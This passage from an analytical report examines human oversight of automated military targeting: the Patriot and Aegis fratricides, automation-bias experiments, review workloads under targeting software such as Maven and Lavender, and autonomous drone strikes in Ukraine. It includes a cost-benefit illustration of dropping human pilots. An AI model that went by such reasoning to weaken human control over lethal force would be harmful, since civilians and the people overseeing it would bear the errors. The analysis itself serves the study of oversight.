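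In the accident, Aegis measured the airliner's position and height correctly, but people had to work out what the aircraft was. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been able to identify an aircraft's type. The official record contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who describe the accident as a case of algorithm aversion in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

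Newer equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and shot it down, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship narrowly missed a second jet, Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos*. Navy officials called the incident preventable.

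### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, an American air- and missile-defence system, was already highly automated when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war. Nine succeeded against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

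The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot system mistook a Tornado for a missile. The Patriot computer classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. As the Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003, its path met those criteria, and the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming directly at them.

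The battery then sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with an encrypted code, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments did not always show. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. They had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired.

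The classification criteria, the transponder, the communications and the training all contributed to the shooting. The British board of inquiry thought the crew could have prevented it by waiting, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Better contact with headquarters would also have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. But someone who saw only that battery's screen had little reason to doubt it. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

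In the other shooting, Patriot classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A military investigation blamed operators at two batteries (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Hawley traces the causes much further back. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and trainers had not taught operators about it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and train them mostly through rote drills. Over 25 years, Patriot had changed from a weapon that people operated into one that they supervised, but the Army had not adapted its training to that change.

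The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, emphasised how rare real targets had been. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only about one per 20,000 sorties but 18 percent of the American Patriot engagements. The risk was probably higher for aircraft that flew near a battery, since many sorties may never have done so. Even so, as in the 1,000-object illustration, real targets were rare enough for a low error rate to produce a large share of wrong shots.

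### Experiments on taking advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants practised on five aircraft with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft with hidden or partly hidden features. After most answers, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

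Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. Those with the least background in AI switched after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed 18 percent of their answers after AI advice, while those who had got them all wrong changed more than 25 percent.

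Taking good advice is sensible, so changing an answer is not the same as automation bias. Participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The switching rates are therefore better evidence of who is most open to AI advice than of who trusts it too much.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed wrong advice separately, using only the easier aircraft, which participants could check against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 percent.

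Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The researchers estimated that, when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The reported rate of rejecting correct advice was nearly the same for cadets (44.4 percent) and the public (45.1 percent). Both figures are probably too high. The researchers calculated the cadets' percentages from 516 rounds. With 236 cadets and five easier aircraft each, that is close to the total number of rounds in which the AI would have given advice, about 520. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues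 acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77 percent correctly in practice against 52 percent for the public, and took the test three years after the public did. They paid attention to the adviser's record, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

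Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in real command posts. Participants had to answer before they saw any advice, but targeting software often shows its label first, so the reviewer may never form an independent opinion. The test also could not measure errors of omission.

### Illustration 3: the value of a checker

In the 1,000-object illustration, the software made 18 true nominations and about 20 false ones, so 48 percent were right. If a careful checker rejected 80 percent of the false nominations and 5 percent of the true ones, about 17 true and 4 false nominations would remain, and about 81 percent would be right.

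A hasty checker accepts every true nomination but rejects only 20 percent of the false ones. This leaves 18 true and about 16 false nominations, so about 53 percent of the accepted nominations are right. If one person checks carefully for half a shift and hastily for the rest, the figure is about 64 percent. Careful and hasty checking look identical on an organisation chart, because both have a human in the loop who approves every target.

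The hasty checker may do poorly because they see only the cropped picture that the software used, not because they are lazy. Neither checker finds the two targets that the software missed.

### One person and a hundred robots

In the final field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, one commander directed a mixed swarm of flying and ground robots at an Army urban training site. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker estimated the commander's workload from five components. The estimates often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions, and the researchers concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots.

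That result counts against the assumption that every robot needs its own operator. The commander could manage so many because he or she assigned tactics to groups while the software handled the individual robots. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about whether the same person could check 100 separate targets.

A commander supervising 100 robots can keep up if each needs one ten-second decision every half hour, because the decisions take about 17 minutes in total. If each robot needs a decision every ten minutes, the commander faces 17 minutes of work in every ten, and the queue keeps growing. Combat makes this worse because robots that meet the same ambush will all need attention at once.

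### When detections outpace review

Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Ukrainian officials stress that the software filters information for people and does not replace their judgement. People still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. The article asks when tired analysts start approving recommendations they cannot properly assess.

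Twelve thousand detections a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 400 hours, or ten people working 40-hour weeks. At ten minutes each, it would take 50 people. The total may include the same vehicle several times, and many detections never lead to a strike. It therefore does not prove that review has become a formality. Detections probably arrive in bursts, though, and a team that copes with the weekly average can still fall far behind during an attack.

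Evidence from Gaza is more contested. Kahn and colleagues state that the Israeli military used two programs, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who alleged that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, even though the reviewers knew the program was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that its systems were tools for analysts and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

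Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Lavender was used to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If so, the reviewers may not have been suffering from automation bias. Someone who faithfully applies a lax threshold will approve many wrong targets, however attentive they are. The Cipher Brief article also asserts that in Gaza people approved AI recommendations without real review, but gives no source.

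In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues say such software helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. The military says people made the final decisions, but neither that assurance nor the reported speed shows how long anyone spent checking a target or how often they rejected one.

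An earlier result shows why the missing detail matters. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If the 20 had to do all the checking that the 2,000 did, each would have about 100 times as much to do. If Maven mainly removed the work of collecting and copying information, each could have at least as much time for checking as people in the earlier cell had.

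Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that software which ranks and filters options limits human judgement before anyone sees the list. An officer with plenty of time to review the top ten of 500 possible targets still has no say over the other 490. American diplomats made a related point at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh).

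### Training, displays and time

Training is the cheapest remedy, and the Patriot inquiries show fairly clearly what it should include. Operators need to know how their system fails, and Patriot crews did not. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, recommended exercises with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". An instructor could feed a crew wrong classifications without warning and see whether they notice. But too many planted errors could teach crews to distrust a system that is usually right, which in a real missile attack could be as deadly as trusting it too much.

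Armies can use the same method to monitor reviewers at work. The Cipher Brief article recommends treating approval rates near 100 percent as a warning. That would identify the hasty checker in the illustration, who approves about 90 percent of nominations, compared with 56 percent for the careful one. The warning is less useful when the software is more accurate. If 95 percent of nominations were right, the careful checker would approve about 91 percent and the hasty one 99 percent. Planting known false nominations and counting how many the reviewer catches would measure checking more directly, but someone would have to remove them before a weapon is assigned.

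Better displays could have helped in both accidents. After the Vincennes inquiry, Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that vital information be separated from the rest. The British review of the Tornado's loss led to a recommendation that the cockpit warn the crew of every kind of transponder failure. These changes give a specific fact to the person who needs it. General explanations of how the AI reached its answer are less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Software could also hide its label until the reviewer has given an opinion, which would protect the reviewer's independence but lengthen the review of every target.

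The remaining option is to slow down. Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints when a situation is about to escalate, and decision logs that others can audit, but they report no trial of the idea. The Tornado case supports adding a delay, since even a short one would probably have changed the classification. Faster software can make time for this. If it finds a supply truck in one minute instead of 20, the commander can spend five of the saved minutes checking the target and still strike sooner. This works only if commanders use some of the time saved to check targets instead of attacking more of them.

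Waiting is much more dangerous when the target is an incoming missile. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, but it accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the largely automatic operation that had been badly suited to Iraq. A battery may face both situations in one night, and its crew may have only a minute to tell which one they are in.

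## Weapons that run without an operator

A warship under attack from a low-flying missile has even less time to respond than a Patriot battery. Navies decided decades ago that people were too slow for the last few seconds, so they fitted ships with guns that can fire by themselves. These guns are among the oldest counterexamples to the claim that missions need human input after launch. The newest are drones that find their own targets over a city or a trench line, but there is far less evidence on how well the drones work.

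### Weapons with a narrow job

The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a rapid-firing gun with its own radars. In automatic mode, its software searches for objects approaching the ship within set limits of speed and direction, tracks the most threatening one, opens fire and keeps correcting the aim. A missile flying just above the waves may first appear on a ship's radar about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it reaches the ship in roughly a minute and a half. It crosses the last 1,500 metres, about the gun's effective range, in five seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each burst would often do so too late.

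A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then crashes into it. Israel's Harpy, which has been in use for decades, attacks only air-defence radars. Its receiver picks up radar signals, its software compares them with a stored list, and the munition dives at the source of a signal that matches. It needs no link to an operator after launch.

Both weapons work because their tasks are narrow. Few friendly objects fly straight at a warship at 300 metres a second, so the gun can identify targets by speed and direction. The munition can identify a military radar by a signal that civilian equipment rarely produces, so it doesn't have to recognise a shape under netting. The gun covers a circle about three kilometres across, and the munition searches an area that people chose on a map. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 objects and 20 targets, the false nominations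 came from the other 980 objects, most of which would be absent over open sea.

A Harpy can suppress air defences without hitting anything. If the radar crew switch off their set to avoid an attack, the munition loses the radar's signal, but the radar can no longer guide missiles at friendly aircraft.

People still choose when to switch the gun on and where to send the munition, and they can choose badly. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse missiles, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 an officer gave the order to fire too early, and a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. The Patriot shootings of 2003 were partly the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, because the Army used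 software suited to heavy missile attacks when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

These weapons show that not every military mission needs a person after launch. Those who defend the general claim that missions do can reply that these weapons carry out only a small class of missions, and that people do the difficult work beforehand by choosing surroundings simple enough for the machine.

Defence against Shahed attack drones also looks like a candidate for full automation, since the Shahed is a familiar type with a known shape. Odessa Journal reported in June 2026 that Ukraine's new interceptor systems automate up to 95 percent of an engagement, from launch to the destruction of the target. An operator still watches the incoming drones, selects one and authorises the attack. Those decisions may take only a few seconds, so the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how much depends on them.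 Many Ukrainian drones fly in the same airspace, and a system that selected its own targets could attack one by mistake.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone, shaped like a small aeroplane and built from plywood and simple parts. A pilot normally flies it by radio. On 3 July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence ministry on electronic warfare, announced that Russia had begun using an autonomous version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

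Three days later, one of these drones flew towards a petrol station in the city, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The fullest account, the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), relies on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station.

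The first evidence that the drone was autonomous is its lack of a radio link. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), reports that it flew in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found no antennas in the wreckage. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also emit no radio signal, and Russia was testing a Molniya of that kind. But Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes the AI version as carrying only a camera and a computer, so there is no cable for a pilot to use.

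The computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module that costs a few hundred dollars. Its maker, Nvidia, confirmed the type from photographs. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module seems weaker evidence than the contents of its memory, because a Jetson Orin can run navigation alone, and Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile.

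Ukrainian officials said the drone's memory was unencrypted. They said it held pictures of the terrain for visual navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If that is accurate, it is strong evidence that the drone was built to find and attack targets without an operator.

The public cannot check this claim, though. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* notes that Russia has not acknowledged the strike. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. The accounts also differ on which drone's memory the experts read. Kramer says it was the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while The Insider says the modules came from the wreckage of other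 drones. If The Insider is right, the conclusion about the fatal drone rests on the inference that it was the same model as the others, which is likely.

Going by these accounts, a steering failure caused the three deaths, and nobody has reported that the software mistook a person for a tank. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality to track particular objects. That training may not have included a petrol station with a building in the way. A pilot watching live video might have steered round the wall, though pilots also crash many drones.

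The flight is therefore a limited counterexample. It shows that Russia can send a drone into a city to attack without a pilot, but the drone missed its apparent target. There is no public count of how many others reached their targets. Some of the AI-guided drones hit something but failed to explode.

The number in use is also uncertain. Beskrestnov said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds a month. Euromaidan Press puts launches towards Zaporizhzhia at up to ten a day, or about 300 a month. It would take a hundred sectors with that launch rate to reach Beskrestnov's figure. Many Molniyas still have pilots. On 14 July one hit a moving car in Kharkiv region, killing the driver. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road* (2026) took the precision of the hit as a sign of live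 piloting.

### Who chose the petrol station?

Kramer reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it picked its exact target, most likely the propane tanks. But dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* says they programmed it only to reach the area of a station. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the drone "independently selected and struck" the station.

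The OECD entry is the least reliable of the three. It is an AI-generated summary that describes the drone hitting the station, which the detailed accounts contradict. In Beskrestnov's general description, the AI Molniya flies to a designated point before it looks for a target, so people probably chose either the station or its surroundings.

The difference affects how much the machine decided. If operators chose the station, the software chose only where on the site to hit, which is fairly close to a missile that receives a building's address and works out which part to strike. The American definition depends on who selects the target, so the drone is autonomous if the target was the tank and arguably only semi-autonomous if it was the station.

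If operators chose a district, the software may have had several stations to pick from. If they had chosen only the city, it could have attacked any propane tank it found, including one behind a restaurant. The larger the area, the longer the software must search, the more chances it has to make a mistake, and the better its target recognition must be. The strike is good evidence for the first kind of autonomy, but no evidence that Russia can manage the last.

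People, not the software, had in any case decided to attack petrol stations as a class. Because civilians buy fuel there, that decision made civilian deaths likely. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. Ukrnafta (2026), a Ukrainian oil company, reports that Russian attacks destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year.

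### The test near Bakhmut

A Ukrainian test two years earlier gave the drones more autonomy. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described it at a Ukrainian embassy press event in London, and New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it public on 10 June. The quadcopters flew a pre-set course to part of the front, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they searched the area and attacked any target in it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the test used ten drones and took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

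The drones sent back no video and had no other link, so nobody watched the attack. Human pilots later flew over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, according to Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test.

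Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) called this the most concrete confirmation yet, if true, that a machine had killed a person on its own decision. The story comes from one man who sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Both armies were fighting hard for Chasiv Yar, so artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the two soldiers. The published accounts don't mention any inspection of the ground just before the test. But Kokhanovskyy volunteered that there was no recording and that the test was a one-off, which a pure sales pitch would probably have left out.

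Even if the drones did kill both men, the result doesn't give a success rate. One of the ten drones may have killed both soldiers, or two may have killed one each, and the rest could have destroyed equipment, attacked tree stumps or crashed on the way.

The error rate is just as unclear. Calculating it requires knowing how many wrong things the drones attacked and how many they could have attacked. If only Russian soldiers were in the area, the software could not have hit a civilian or a Ukrainian, so a clean record there would not show how it would behave in a village. An instruction to attack everything also removes most of the need to tell one thing from another. As with the ship gun, people picked a place where they hoped nearly everything was a target.

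A wounded soldier or one trying to surrender would have been a target too. Small Wars Journal points out that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, so it is hard to check afterwards whether an attack was lawful. Without these records, it is also hard for an army to improve the software.

### The V2U and the two statements by CSIS

Analysts call the V2U fully autonomous more often than any other Russian drone. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said it could search for and select targets by itself and that it carried an Nvidia computer, the same kind investigators later found in the Molniyas. Beskrestnov told NV that the Molniya system looked very similar to the V2U's. He said Russia had been trying to test the V2U for several years, and he thought its developers had succeeded in training the neural network.

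Beskrestnov follows Russian drones closely, but this is his opinion of the other side's system, and it comes without figures for hits, misses or wrong targets. Conflicting claims about the Shahed are a reason for some caution. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quoted a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, calling a new model an autonomous platform that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". A year later, Beskrestnov said that fully automated Shaheds were "only a matter of time". If Beskrestnov is right, Klochkov either described a prototype or overstated what the drone could do.

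CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that no one has fielded end-to-end autonomy. Both statements can be true if "fully autonomous" means only that no operator takes part after launch.

A comparison of what people settle beforehand makes the difference clearer. The entries for the drones follow the reports and may be wrong in detail:

| Weapon | Settled by people before launch or switching on | Left to the machine |
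|---|---|---|
| Ship defence gun | When to switch on; which speeds and directions count as a threat | Detecting, tracking and firing |
| Radar-seeking munition | Search area; types of radar | Finding a transmitter and diving at it |
| AI Molniya | The station or its area; terrain pictures; types of object | Navigating, picking an object and attacking |
| Bakhmut quadcopters | Route and search area | Searching and attacking whatever they find |
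| End-to-end autonomy as CSIS describes it | The goal | Planning, navigating, finding the target and choosing how to strike |

CSIS does not draw this distinction, but it uses the strict meaning when it dismisses "marketing noise" and the loose one when it urges the United States to start experimenting. The loose meaning is more useful for assessing the claim about human input after launch, because a V2U that finds and hits targets without an operator would be a counterexample even though CSIS would not call it end-to-end. Evidence of how often the V2U does this is missing.

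### Ukrainian use by autumn 2026

According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. The same article reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. This ban can't be literally true, since Ukrainian factories build guidance for that stage into tens of thousands of drones a month. A ban on AI choosing the target would be more plausible, but Bondar had said that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI.

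In June, while he was Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov called drones that search for and destroy targets the "next step", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. President Zelensky dismissed him in July. On 30 July, Fedorov said in an interview that Ukraine had used strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio connection to a pilot. Kramer (2026) reported in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that the drone was not in mass production. By then, nobody had reported any deaths from these tests.

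In October Radio Svoboda ran a report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI under the headline "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator". The soldier it quotes seems to describe something less radical, which is target recognition for a person watching a screen. He is delighted that the AI detects a target a kilometre away, before he can see it, and puts a square around it.

The Khartiia brigade's Bumblebee drones go further because they can work with or without a pilot. LB.ua identifies their maker as Swift Beat, a company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whose optimism about military AI Ramos disputes. Having both modes is a sensible compromise, because a unit can use the pilot while the link holds and the software when the link fails. It also means that reports of "autonomous drones" in action may describe flights that had a pilot throughout.

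Ukraine had moved from a single test to occasional use, but piloted drones still carried out most missions. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be in use there within a few years.

### An attacker who accepts errors

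All these drones make mistakes, and whether the mistakes matter depends on who is using the drones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an independent drone hits its intended target on 20 percent of flights, something else on 30 percent and nothing on the rest. When its link works, a piloted drone hits the target on 40 percent of flights and something else on 2 percent. Jamming cuts the link on three flights in four, and the drone is then lost, so over all flights it hits the target 10 percent of the time and something else 0.5 percent.

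If a successful hit is worth 50 drones to an attacker who doesn't care about wrong strikes, each independent flight gains an average of 10 drones' worth and loses one drone, for a net gain of 9. A piloted flight nets 4. This attacker does better without the pilot, even before counting the cost of training and protecting crews.

An attacker who considers a wrong strike as bad as losing 50 drones gets the opposite result. The independent drone now causes a net loss of 6 per flight, while the piloted one still gains almost 4. The software, the jamming and the target are the same in both cases. The two options are about equal if a wrong strike counts as 17 lost drones.

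Human input after launch can therefore be an operational necessity for one army and a waste of pilots for another. Russia's choice of Zaporizhzhia suits an attacker that needs such input, because no Russian soldiers live in the city and a drone that hits the wrong thing would harm Ukrainians. Over a contested trench, the same drone could attack the troops who launched it, which even a commander indifferent to civilian deaths would want to prevent.

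A pilot can spare bystanders only if the pilot or the commander wants to, so keeping one would not have made such an attacker more careful. First-person-view drones normally have a pilot, yet Ukraine's Prosecutor General has documented more than 11,000 Russian attacks on civilians with them since 2024, according to Euromaidan Press.

Kramer reports that some experts argue weapons with AI are safer than unguided bombs and artillery shells, which fall without any check on what is below. That is a fair point about shells, which have never had human input after firing. An army that replaces shells with weapons that use recognition software may well hit fewer wrong targets, but it may hit more if it uses the same software to replace pilots.

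Tolerance for error helps less when the mission requires hitting a specific target. If the aim is to make a road dangerous, a drone can succeed by attacking the first military truck it recognises. If the aim is to stop a delivery of shells for tomorrow's attack, the drone has to destroy the particular truck carrying them. Sending 20 drones instead of five does not solve this problem unless the software can tell that truck from the others. Decoys also become more effective, because no operator is there to redirect a drone heading for a cheap inflatable.

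A drone without a link cannot transmit what it hit. If it crashes into a wall, its makers learn nothing from the flight unless another sensor or a news report shows them the result. This qualifies CSIS's statement that Russia is learning from every engagement. After the Bakhmut test, Ukrainian pilots had to go and look at the result. In Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian investigators who recovered the unexploded Molniyas may know more about how those flights ended than the units that launched them.
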